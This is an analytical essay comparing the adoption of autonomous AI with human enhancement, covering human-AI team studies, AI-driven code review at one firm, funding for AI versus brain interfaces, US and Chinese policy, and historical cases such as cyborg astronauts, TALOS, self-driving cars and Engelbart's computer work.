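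People probably stopped being useful sooner in chess than they would in other work. Its rules are fixed, nobody disputes who won, and a program can easily play a huge number of practice games. A hospital can't try out a million treatments overnight, and a lawyer's client may not know what he wants. On the other hand, freestyle players had an hour or more for their moves, so being slow hurt them less than it would hurt many businesses.

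### When a team beats the better of its members

The chess pattern also appears in laboratory studies. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. An effect size here is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary.

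On average, the teams did better than people alone, by 0.64. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The result depended heavily on which one that was:

| Comparison | Team against the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 (could be chance) |

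Two tasks from the same experiment show the difference. People identified birds correctly 81 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, but together they reached 90 percent. When detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73 percent and people 55 percent, and together they scored 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule the AI.

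This gets harder as AI improves. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 cases right, and a checker changes ten of its answers. If she corrects six mistakes and spoils four good answers, the team gets 92 right. If the AI improves to 98 and she still changes ten answers, she can correct at most two mistakes and must spoil at least eight good answers, so the team gets at most 92, fewer than the AI would alone. To help, she would have to correct more answers than she spoils when only one in fifty is wrong.

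Showing people explanations of the AI's answers, or how confident it was in them, made no significant difference. Dividing the work in advance, so that the person and the AI each do what they are better at, looks more promising, but only three of the experiments tried it. Vaccaro and colleagues also had to leave out tasks that a person or an AI could do only with the other's help, which may be where teams are most useful.

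### Trials since then

Most of the AI systems in those experiments were much weaker than today's. Newer medical trials comparing people with language models also used models that have since been surpassed, but they show a similar pattern. Goh and colleagues (2025) gave 92 doctors difficult patient cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with ordinary reference material, but no better than GPT-4 alone. Bean and colleagues (2025) tested 1,298 members of the public on medical scenarios. Language models alone named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in less than 35 percent, no better than people who used whatever they normally would at home. A patient may leave out the important symptom or misunderstand the answer, and such failures can lose most of the benefit of the model's medical knowledge.

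A Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening enrolled more than 105,000 women (Hernström et al., 2025). Two radiologists normally read each scan, but in the AI group, software sorted the scans by risk and sent most of them to only one. That group's radiologists found 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings. The AI both equipped the radiologists and replaced nearly half of their reading. The trial had no group in which the software worked alone, so it can't show whether the remaining radiologist was necessary.

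Becker and colleagues (2025) found that 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them faster.

In scientific peer review, people still raise points that AI reviewers miss. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Of the points that only the AI reviewers raised, 81.8 percent were correct. But a panel of three AI reviewers made only about half of the specific criticisms that a human panel made, and the AI reviewers repeated one another far more than people did. A mixed panel therefore catches more than a panel of only people or only AI. Journals may not keep mixed panels, however. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, expects AI to end up both writing and reviewing papers, because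 it produces text faster than people can read it.

### Review at a firm that doubled its output

Something close to what Kostakos predicts has begun at one software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told the engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. He measured output in merged pull requests, which are code changes the company accepts, normally after a colleague has checked them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

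The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44, though in their main estimate, He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to AI use. By the end, AI was writing about 90 percent of the changes.

The number of people checking them grew much more slowly:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
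| People acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

People still reviewed more changes in total than before, because there were so many more to review. But the typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout the study, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Late in the study, the company began to let some changes through with only automated approval.

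Code quality did not obviously suffer. Developers did not undo a larger share of the changes, and AI-written changes were no more likely to be followed by a bug fix than by a new feature. These crude measures can miss security holes and code that will be hard to maintain. The company also did not limit spending on AI tools, so other firms may move more slowly.

He and colleagues did not study competition, and the pressure in this case came from a manager's target. The case still supports Gwern's argument about the slowest step, because when the machine's part of the work sped up, the company kept pace mainly by bypassing its reviewers.

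AI developers have an especially strong reason to do the same because they are racing one another to build the next model. Anthropic reported in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings and has a commercial interest in the result, so the figure needs independent confirmation. Leading research and development also involves much more than writing code. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June, Anthropic said Claude had written over 80 percent of the code the company merged in May.

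### What keeps people in

Liability gives employers a reason to keep a person who signs off on the software's decisions. A hospital that lets software diagnose patients without a doctor may have nobody else to share the blame when a diagnosis is wrong. But a person can sign off without checking carefully, as the approvals without comment suggest. Insurers might also agree to cover the software once its record is long enough for them to price the risk.

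Customers' trust best protects people from being replaced where mistakes are rare and terrible. In METR's tests, AI agents succeed about half the time on their longest tasks, and few passengers would board an aircraft whose software had that success rate. This protection weakens as the software becomes more reliable and customers get used to it.

Tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that nobody has written down, may last longer. At the software company, adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44 percent in code collections started since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, a gain that could be due to chance. Old code is full of decisions whose reasons only long-serving engineers remember. However, the newer collections also use more modern technology, which could explain part of the difference. Brynjolfsson points out that knowledge in a worker's head gives the worker bargaining power,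 but an employer can own it once it is digitised. An AI assistant that records how experts solve problems can therefore help them now and make them easier to replace later. Acemoglu and colleagues want intellectual property rules to protect workers' expertise.

Law is the strongest of these protections because it binds every competitor in a country, so nobody loses business to a domestic rival by obeying it. Professional chess players still make a living, although a phone can beat them, because ordinary tournaments forbid computer help. Airline regulators still require two pilots. But national laws don't bind foreign rivals, and the pressure is greatest in war. Gwern describes how the US Air Force struggled to hire enough pilots to oversee its drones, and how there were signs that their oversight was becoming a formality.

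A law can also keep a person in a job after she has stopped improving the results. She may still be worth having because she can refuse to go along with something dangerous. But a rival the law doesn't cover, and who doesn't value that refusal, can save time and money by leaving her out.

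## What do developers and governments choose to fund?

Developers and governments both spend far more on AI than on enhancing people. Four American technology companies plan to spend about 170 times as much on infrastructure in 2026, much of it for AI, as 31 brain-interface companies have ever raised. Neither the US nor the Chinese government treats human enhancement as an alternative to AI. Competition explains part of the gap, as some of the people involved have said. But AI also has paying customers and is progressing fast, so it would attract a lot of money even without a race.

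### Two founders who back both routes

Elon Musk and Sam Altman have both argued that people should merge with machines, and each has founded both an AI company and a brain-interface company. They started OpenAI with several others in 2015, before either had a brain-interface company.

Musk founded Neuralink the following year. In 2017 he told the blogger Tim Urban that people would either be left behind, like a house cat, or find a way to merge with AI. GeekWire reported that he expected a product for severe brain injuries in about four years and one for healthy people in eight to ten. He later told Axios that humans must merge with machines to overcome the "existential threat" of AI. He thought that even a friendly AI would leave people behind, but that a fast enough interface would give them "the option to go along for the ride" (quoted in *Wiring the Brain for AI*).

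Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in July 2023. He said he would pause work on superintelligence if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so he would try to build it in a good way (NBC San Diego, *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China*). He also said xAI was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI (McBride and Metz, 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’*).

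Musk predicted at the launch that superintelligence would arrive within five or six years, by 2028 or 2029. In 2017 he had forecast that brain interfaces for healthy people would arrive between 2025 and 2027. By his own dates, the interfaces would have come one to four years before superintelligence. Neuralink has since fallen well behind that schedule and is still testing its implant on patients.

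AI receives far more money than human enhancement. Neuralink has raised $1.24 billion since it was founded. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in 2026 and put $16.4 billion of capital spending into AI in the third quarter, according to Sriram (2026), in *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*. That is about $1.25 billion a week, roughly what Neuralink has raised in total.

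Some of Musk's spending on AI goes into a profitable line of business rather than into beating OpenAI. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reports that the AI unit, which also includes the social network X, earned most of its $7.6 billion in revenue that quarter by renting out computing capacity. Its customers include Anthropic and Google, which compete with xAI. A company that cared only about reaching superintelligence first would be unlikely to rent computers to its rivals.

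Altman has given different reasons at different times. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email, which became public through their later court battle, is one of the clearest examples of a developer naming a rival as the reason not to wait.

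In his 2017 essay on merging with AI, Altman names no rival. He argues that science eventually achieves whatever the laws of physics allow, so superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain interfaces will all happen unless we destroy ourselves first. He wanted humans and AI to merge because he thought two species that both want to be dominant would come into conflict, and he would rather have everyone on one team.

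In 2025 Sam Altman co-founded Merge Labs in a personal capacity, and in January 2026 OpenAI announced an investment in it. The company hopes to communicate with neurons through molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes in the brain. It raised $252 million, according to Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026), but The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs* reports that OpenAI's contribution is unknown. OpenAI itself announced a $40 billion funding round in March 2025, about 160 times as much.

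OpenAI's reasons for investing were mostly about products. Its *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes brain interfaces as a natural way for anyone to interact with AI. OpenAI expects AI to speed up the research and, once the device works, to interpret the user's intentions from weak and noisy signals. So in OpenAI's plan the interface depends on capable AI and is likely to come after it. This dependence also makes the interface an awkward tool for keeping AI under control, since users would rely on the AI to interpret what they want.

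### How large is the gap?

PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) gives the best available total for brain interface funding, $4.32 billion for 31 companies over all years. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend a combined $720 to $740 billion on data centers and other capital projects in 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). At about $2 billion a day, the four companies would spend the equivalent of the brain interface total in a little over two days.

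The comparison is rough. The first figure comes from an incomplete index of private investment, and it leaves out most public research money and the budgets of large medical device companies. It also covers only brain interfaces, not embryo selection or brain emulation. The second figure includes warehouses, as well as data centers that handle email and video. Many of the AI chips also run assistants that people use at work, which makes them part of the human-AI team route, and the same chip can run autonomous agents at other times.

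The two figures also cover different periods, since the brain-interface figure spans many years and the other spans one. The rounds that PL Neuro dates to 2026 add up to at least $1.8 billion. The table shows how much these choices affect the comparison, using $730 billion for the four companies.

| Comparison | AI money for each dollar of brain-interface money |
|---|---|
| All brain-interface funding to date against 2026 capital spending | $170 |
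| 2026 funding against 2026 capital spending | $400 |
| The same, if the index misses half the funding and only a fifth of the capital spending is for autonomous AI | $40 |

The last row is a deliberately generous guess, and the gap is still very large. The AI side also leaves out researchers' salaries and SpaceX. Gerut puts SpaceX's capital spending for the year at about $70 billion, while Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report, puts it at $88.1 billion.

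Brain-interface funding is growing quickly, though. More than 40 percent of the money in the index was raised in 2026. The largest rounds that year included $400 million for Science Corporation, which makes retinal implants, and $250 million for Precision Neuroscience, which makes a thin film of electrodes that sits on the brain's surface.

Most of this money is for medicine. Precision Neuroscience (2026) plans to spend its new funds on clinical work, regulatory review and preparing to sell its device. In *'The brain can recover': Ackman backs Precision Neuroscience*, Dina (2026) reports that Bill Ackman, the company's best-known investor, spoke of helping people recover from neurological injuries. Neuralink and Merge Labs, whose founders talk about merging with AI, account for about $1.5 billion of the index, but Neuralink spends much of its share on medical trials. The amount that goes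 specifically into helping healthy people keep up with AI is therefore smaller than the index total.

Some investors expect a market for enhancement. Bloomberg describes a belief in Silicon Valley that people will be willing, and "perhaps compelled", to augment their brains to take advantage of AI. For example, if lawyers with implants won more cases, other lawyers might feel they had to get them too. Competition can push people towards enhancement as well as away from it, but the push towards it can't start until a device gives healthy people an advantage.

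### What the two governments want

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, begins by saying that the US is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It compares this to the space race and says the US has to win. The plan also says that AI will complement American workers, not replace them. By this it means that people will use AI tools, and it has no program for enhancing people.

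China's State Council also published a plan in 2017 to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. China's "AI Plus" policy, from August 2025, puts more emphasis on using AI. It aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, targets that a country can meet without building superintelligence.

The US and Chinese governments both spend heavily on AI. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, such as drones, in fiscal year 2026. Bank of America estimated that total Chinese investment in AI would reach up to 700 billion yuan ($98 billion) in 2025, including about 400 billion yuan from the government.

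Public funding for brain research is much smaller. The main American program, the BRAIN Initiative at the National Institutes of Health, had $680 million in 2023 and $321 million in 2025. Its purpose is to understand the brain and treat its disorders. China's national brain project, which began in 2021, reportedly had a budget of 5 billion yuan over five years. That averages 1 billion yuan a year, or about 0.25% of what the bank estimated the Chinese government would spend on AI in 2025. Part of the project's budget goes to AI modelled on the brain.

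The American program that came closest to trying to help humans keep up with AI was DARPA's Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology program. In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, chose six teams to develop brain interfaces for healthy soldiers, with possible uses including controlling drones and defending computer networks. The program's manager, Al Emondi, expected AI and autonomous weapons to make some conflicts too fast for people to manage with existing technology. He wanted interfaces that would let commanders remain meaningfully involved.

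This is almost exactly the integration argument, made by a military agency worried about speed. But DARPA took autonomous weapons for granted and wanted the interface to help people work with them, not to replace them. The funding was also small. Carnegie Mellon University's award was up to about $19.5 million. If all six teams had received that much, the total would have been $117 million over four years, less than 1 percent of the Pentagon's 2026 request for autonomous systems.

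DARPA's other work on the brain has been more medical. An earlier program, Neural Engineering System Design, aimed to read signals from a million neurons, mainly to restore sight, hearing or speech. It funded Paradromics, whose speech implant is now in human trials. One exception was Targeted Neuroplasticity Training, which tested whether stimulating nerves could help healthy people learn skills such as foreign languages faster.

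China has a more explicit industrial policy for brain interfaces. In August 2025, seven government departments published a plan to achieve breakthroughs in the main technologies by 2027 and to have two or three globally influential companies by 2030. Besides medical devices, the plan proposes consumer products and equipment to monitor workers in dangerous industries such as mining and nuclear power. That October, the Communist Party's proposals for the next five-year plan listed brain interfaces among the industries of the future, along with quantum technology and nuclear fusion.

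Investors seem to have responded. Eight of the Chinese companies in PL Neuro's index have together raised about $820 million, roughly 70 percent of it in 2026. But this money does not necessarily fund enhancement, since products such as headsets that detect when miners are tired do not make people more intelligent.

The Chinese government is cautious about human enhancement but open to some research on it. Ethics guidelines from its science ministry in 2024 allow some research into improving attention, sleep and memory for non-medical purposes, provided it is strictly regulated and clearly beneficial. The country's 2017 AI plan had been more ambitious, calling for research into "hybrid" intelligence that combines people and machines and learns and thinks at or above the human level. This was one of many lines of AI research in the plan, which also included work on autonomous machines.

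Both governments treat brain interfaces mainly as medicine, and China also treats them as an industry. When they consider enhancement, they treat it as a complement to AI. Neither allows clinics to edit embryos that will become children, though this form of enhancement might eventually have a large effect.

There is a little rivalry over enhancement too. In December 2020, John Ratcliffe, then the US director of national intelligence, wrote that China had run tests on its own soldiers in the hope of giving them biologically enhanced abilities. He published no evidence, and his claim did not lead to anything like the investment governments have made in AI.

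### Does the money follow rivals or customers?

AI companies have many more customers than implant companies do. According to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026), Google's cloud business took in $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Google said it could not meet all the demand for its data centers. Even without competitors, a company with those sales would build more of them. Hardly anyone can buy a brain implant outside a clinical trial, and no healthy person has a practical reason to want one yet.

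A shortage of investors doesn't seem to be holding Neuralink back either. Its shares recently sold privately at prices that valued the company at up to $42 billion, up from $9 billion in its last funding round, as 凤凰网科技's *马斯克旗下脑机接口公司Neuralink估值增长四倍，达420亿美元* (2026) reports. The shares are thinly traded, and buyers may mostly want a stake in anything Musk owns. But at that price, Neuralink could sell a tenth of itself for $4.2 billion, nearly as much as the whole index. More money would pay for more engineers and trials, but it would not shorten the patients' follow-up year. This supports the ease reading, on which enhancement is slower because it is harder.

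Companies' spending is stronger evidence of competition when it exceeds what their customers and investors can easily justify. In the third quarter of 2026, Google, Meta and Amazon had a combined shortfall of $45.2 billion in free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, compared with a surplus of $36.4 billion a year earlier. Investors were alarmed, and these three companies and Microsoft lost about $900 billion in market value after reporting their results. The four still plan to spend $232 billion in the fourth quarter. Only Microsoft lowered its forecast for the year, and it did so because suppliers were late.

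Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained this kind of spending in September 2025 by saying that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the bigger risk. If superintelligence came sooner than a company expected, he said, the company would be out of position. This fear of being late helps explain why AI companies spend so much on AI. It explains why they spend so little on implants only if they also believe that AI is the faster route.

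When Musk and many researchers called for a six-month pause in 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, rejected the idea, arguing that if the research didn't happen in America, it would happen in China. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called it "sort of a collective action problem". Fortune (2023) reports both remarks. Hinton's carries more weight because he had just left Google to warn about AI, so he had little to gain from defending its research.

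Asked in May 2025 whether the United States would pause AI if it became dangerous, Vice President JD Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too, and Americans could then end up enslaved to Chinese AI. Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on China, said in a 2023 conversation with Elon Musk that he feared Chinese leaders would not slow down even if they took warnings about AI seriously.

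These statements are good evidence that people cite rivalry as a reason not to pause AI. But none of these people says he would wait for human enhancement if his rivals did. Musk comes closest, because he said he would rather pause and he already owns an implant company, but his case is doubtful too. He registered xAI in Nevada about two weeks before the letter calling for a pause appeared.

### Is the race real or a sales pitch?

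Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies the risks of AI, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence that China's government is racing for superintelligence, and that American companies and politicians have promoted the idea of such a race. Promoting it could start a real race, because a government that hears its rival is racing has a reason to race too. He and Stephen Cave made part of this argument in 2018, when they warned that talk of a race could be harmful even if nobody was racing.

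China's emphasis on adoption supports him, and so does Musk's account of his meetings in China. Musk told Gallagher that Chinese leaders seemed to take seriously the idea that a superintelligence could replace the Communist Party, and he thought they would be open to working on international rules.

Companies also have an interest in describing AI development as a race with China. In March 2025, OpenAI, which was facing copyright lawsuits, told the White House that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train on any data while American companies could not use copyrighted work. Executives tend to make a different case to investors. When Musk presented SpaceX's results in October 2026, he said the company's annual recurring revenue could reach $500 billion to $1 trillion by the end of 2027, according to Financial Express' *SpaceX's AI boom pays off* (2026). A company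 that expects that much revenue has enough reason to build AI even without competition from China.

But Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is mainly about governments, and it is weaker for companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has said his goal is human-level AI. In September 2025, after Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper came out, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his company's ultimate aim was superintelligence. American companies also compete fiercely with each other, and would do so even if China had no AI industry; Altman's email to Musk, for example, was about Google.

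If talk of a race between the United States and China is partly a sales pitch, an AI agreement between them would remove one excuse for building AI quickly, but developers would still have customers and domestic competitors. The agreement could matter more if officials sincerely believe in the race, because they would no longer have to fear what the other side was building. In either case, the agreement alone would do little to move money into human enhancement, which both governments fund for other reasons.

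## When a machine and an enhanced human could do the same job, which was adopted first?

Space exploration, clearing buildings in combat, driving and office work have each been done both by machines and by people with better tools. Machines came into regular use first in space and in combat. People with better tools came first in driving, by about five years, and in office work, by about forty. In all four cases, the easier option was adopted first. Competition often sped up whichever option was already ahead, but it didn't determine which came first.

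These cases help check the argument because they don't depend on what executives say about their motives. In each case, people seriously tried or proposed both a machine and an enhanced human for the same task.

### Adapting the astronaut

The word "cyborg" comes from a plan to redesign astronauts. In *Cyborgs and Space*, Clynes and Kline (1960) argued that adapting the body to space would be more logical than taking an earthly environment along. They called sealed cabins "dangerous temporizing" and compared an astronaut in one to a fish that carries a little water onto land.

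Their main device was a small pump under the skin. A sensor would measure something such as blood pressure or radiation, and the pump would inject the right drug without the astronaut having to think about it. Pumps that could release a hundredth of a millilitre a day for 200 days already existed, and researchers had tried them in rats and rabbits. Other parts of the plan were much further off. A machine running on solar or nuclear energy would recover oxygen from the astronaut's carbon dioxide, so he would not need to breathe. On long flights, drugs or cooling would put the crew into something like hibernation.

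The plan had a practical purpose. Clynes and Kline estimated that an astronaut uses 10 pounds of oxygen, fluid and food a day, or 3,650 pounds (about 1.7 tonnes) a year.

NASA paid for a follow-up study, which appeared in 1963, but it never adapted an astronaut in this way. A Soviet probe had hit the Moon the year before the article came out, and Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in a sealed cabin seven months after it. Robotic probes have since visited every planet in the solar system, while nobody has travelled much farther than the Moon.

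Engineers already knew from submarines and high-altitude aircraft how to keep people alive in a sealed space, but nobody has yet built an artificial lung that would let a healthy person stop breathing. Recycling water gave engineers another way to save weight, and by 2023 the International Space Station was recovering 98 percent of its crew's water.

The United States and the Soviet Union were racing into space at the time, and Clynes and Kline pointed out that Soviet scientists were working on many of the same problems. Competitors in a race favour whatever works soonest, so the rivalry may have encouraged the use of sealed cabins. But the race to the Moon ended in 1969, and space agencies still use sealed cabins, even for people who spend a year in orbit. The difficulty of adapting the human body to space is enough to explain this.

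### The first person through the door

In 2014, Admiral William McRaven, the head of US Special Operations Command, explained why the command was developing powered armour. One of its soldiers had died going through a door during a hostage rescue in Afghanistan, and a young officer had asked why they still had no way to protect people doing that. McRaven expected his troops to have the suit by 2018, according to The Washington Times (2014).

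The Tactical Assault Light Operator Suit, or TALOS, would have combined armour with a motorised skeleton, displays, communications and a power supply. These parts depended on each other. For example, heavier armour needs stronger motors, which need a bigger battery, which adds more weight. A spokesman quoted in *SOCOM’s Iron Man suit is officially dead* (Keller, 2019) blamed "complex subsystem interdependencies" for the missed deadline and said the prototype was unsuitable for close combat. The project cost at least $80 million over five years, but it produced some useful parts, including lighter armour and a device that steadies small arms.

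Meanwhile, a former Navy SEAL and two partners founded Shield AI in 2015 to build a small drone called Nova for the same danger. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Autonomous Tactical Airborne Drone* describes how Nova explores a building by itself, avoids obstacles and sends back a map and live video. According to the company, Janes reports, American and allied special forces have used Nova in combat since 2018, the year the suit was due.

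Shield AI's Nova drone was adopted first, but it didn't take over the whole job, because soldiers may still have to enter a building after the drone shows them what is inside. Shield AI has since discontinued Nova. One of the company's founders said in *Shield AI took its drones from the 'Batcave' to the battlefield* (Mathews, 2025) that the Pentagon's budget for such drones was fairly small.

The Pentagon is now buying small attack drones in much larger numbers. It had ordered 20,000 by early June 2026, against a target of 30,000, and only one company had completed its order, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026). The money spent on TALOS would have bought 16,000 of them at $5,000 each. Many of these drones are not autonomous, though. A soldier steers them through a camera, in one model over a fibre-optic cable up to 20 kilometres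 long. They protect the soldier by letting him fight from further away.

Rivalry helps explain the size of these orders. In dpa-AFX's *War Department Buys 30000 Drones, Ordering 60,000 More*, the official Owen West says America's adversaries are expanding their drone forces "at an alarming rate". The Pentagon put more than $6 billion into uncrewed systems in the year to November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*. But rivalry doesn't explain why the American suit failed. The Americans abandoned it even though Russia had shown off a combat suit with a supposed powered skeleton a few months earlier, in August 2018.

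### Watching a car that drives itself

Google tried to make driving safer by having people supervise self-driving cars, but gave up on this approach. In the autumn of 2012, it lent self-driving Lexus cars to employees from outside the project for the freeway part of their commute. The employees promised to watch the road constantly and knew that cameras were filming them. Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) reports that one of them turned round to look for his laptop on the back seat while the car was going 65 miles an hour. Two former Google engineers, quoted on DSHR's Blog (2026), described employees climbing into the back seat or out of an open window while the car was moving.

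Engineers call the difficulty of returning control from a car to its driver the handoff problem. In an American government study from 2015, some drivers took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert and take back control. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels about 500 metres in that time. The driver then has to work out what is happening before acting. Better software can make the problem worse, because a driver who hasn't had to intervene for a month has little reason to keep watching.

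Google saw highway autopilot as a quick way to get on the market, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature*. Competition, if anything, therefore favoured the version with a driver. Google dropped it anyway and decided to build cars that need no driver, which would also serve people who can't drive.

Tesla took the quicker route of assisting human drivers and switched on its Autopilot system in 2015. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

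Both approaches are growing. Teslarati's *Tesla buyers are buying for Full Self-Driving and not for the car* (2026) reports that Tesla had 1.75 million active users of its supervised driving system in the third quarter of 2026, and that more than 75 percent of the new cars it delivered in North America came with a subscription. Waymo operates in 15 American cities and provided 15 million rides in 2025, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026). Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026) reports that Waymo provided 1.53 million rides in California in September 2026, but that it now drives nearly half its miles without a passenger.

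Driver assistance is also a much better business so far. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion. Tesla charges American subscribers $99 a month for software whose mistakes the driver has to catch. A supervised system can make mistakes fairly often and still be worth buying, which is the main reason driver assistance reached the market first.

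The driverless car is probably ahead by the stricter standard of outperforming people. Waymo's own researchers reported in 2025 that its cars had about 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles than human drivers would have had in the same places.

### Engelbart's head start

The personal computer is the best case for the human route. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, set out his research program in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He imagined an architect designing a building on a screen while the computer did the calculations and redrew the plans. To show how much tools matter, he tied a pencil to a brick and measured how much more slowly people wrote with it.

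In December 1968, Douglas Engelbart demonstrated a working system to an audience in San Francisco. It had a mouse, links between documents, and a way for two people in different cities to edit the same page while talking by video. Several of his staff later moved to Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, which built a personal computer with a mouse and windows in 1973. Apple sold the same ideas to the public with the Macintosh in 1984. About 8 percent of American households owned a computer that year, and just over half did by 2000.

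Autonomous AI had much the same opportunity. Between 1966 and 1972, other researchers at Engelbart's institute built a robot called Shakey, and the Pentagon's research agency funded both their project and Engelbart's. Shakey could work out that it had to push a ramp against a platform to reach a block, but it was slow and needed specially prepared rooms. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. By 1985, accountants could buy spreadsheet programs, but no machine they could buy was able to do their job.

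Competition between countries didn't change this. In 1982, Japan began a ten-year project to build computers that could reason and understand speech. The United States responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over the next decade, partly on a self-driving vehicle. Both countries had money and a rival to beat, but neither built a machine that could replace a professional, because the problem was too hard.

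An accountant with a spreadsheet counts as enhanced even by a strict standard, because she could recalculate a company's budget in seconds, which the best accountant without one could not do. The software was useless without someone like her. For more than half a century after 1965, tools transformed office work, but machines did not replace office workers.

But this route was easy because the person supplied everything the computer lacked, and Engelbart didn't have to alter anyone's brain. Even the training he asked for was too much for most people. His system had a second keyboard with five keys, which users pressed in combinations like piano chords, and buyers preferred computers they could use straight away.

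Personal computers also eventually helped the development of autonomous AI. People used them to write much of the text that language models learn from, and video games created the market for the graphics chips on which developers first trained large neural networks.

### Enhancements that spread

Some changes to the human body have also spread widely, but most took decades. Generative AI has spread much faster. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users about two months after its release in November 2022. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2026 that the company's Gemini app had reached one billion users, according to the Associated Press' *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026).

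| Technology | Starting point | Later reach | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine childhood vaccines | Under 5% of the world's infants had three doses against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough in 1974 | 85% of infants | 50 years |
| IVF | First birth in 1978 | More than 8 million births | 40 years |
| Cochlear implants | US approval in 1984 | One million implants | 38 years |
| Google's Gemini app | Release in 2023, under the name Bard | One billion users | 3.5 years |
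| COVID-19 vaccines | Mass vaccination from December 2020 | More than half the world's people | About 1 year |

COVID-19 vaccines spread faster than any chatbot. They were usually free, took a few minutes and protected people against an immediate danger. A cochlear implant requires surgery and is for people with severe hearing loss, while IVF mostly helps people who have trouble conceiving. Vaccines are the only entry in the table that gives healthy people a bodily ability they didn't have. Their spread shows that billions of people will accept an enhancement if it is cheap, safe and clearly useful, so public reluctance might not be what holds back brain enhancement.

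The vaccines were also quick to test. Pfizer's main trial enrolled about 43,000 people and produced a result in under four months, because by then 170 participants had caught the disease, nearly all of them in the placebo group. Researchers testing embryo editing for intelligence would have to wait for the children to grow up.

Governments raced each other to vaccinate against Covid-19. Russia approved its vaccine in August 2020, before the large trial had begun, and named it Sputnik V after the satellite. So rivals compete to enhance people when they expect the benefit within months.

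### How often did rivalry decide?

In all four cases, the option adopted first was also the easier one to get working. Rivalry did not decide the order in any of them.

| Task | Human route | Machine route | First in regular use | Main reason | Effect of rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring space | Adapt the astronaut's body | Robotic probes, or a sealed cabin for an unaltered astronaut | Probes, then cabins | Difficulty | Sped up probes and cabins |
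| Entering a defended building | Powered suit | Scouting drone | Drone | Difficulty | Increased later drone orders |
| Driving | Driver assistance | Driverless car | Driver assistance | Difficulty | Rewarded the system that companies could sell sooner |
| Office work | Personal computer | Autonomous AI | Personal computer | Difficulty | Pushed governments to fund AI, without success |

Cost and regulation mattered too. Most American states require no special permit for a driver-assistance system, for example, while California requires several for a driverless taxi. But these factors are hard to separate from the difficulty of full automation. Regulators are stricter with driverless cars because no driver is there to correct a mistake, and Waymo spends so much partly because its software has to work without that help.

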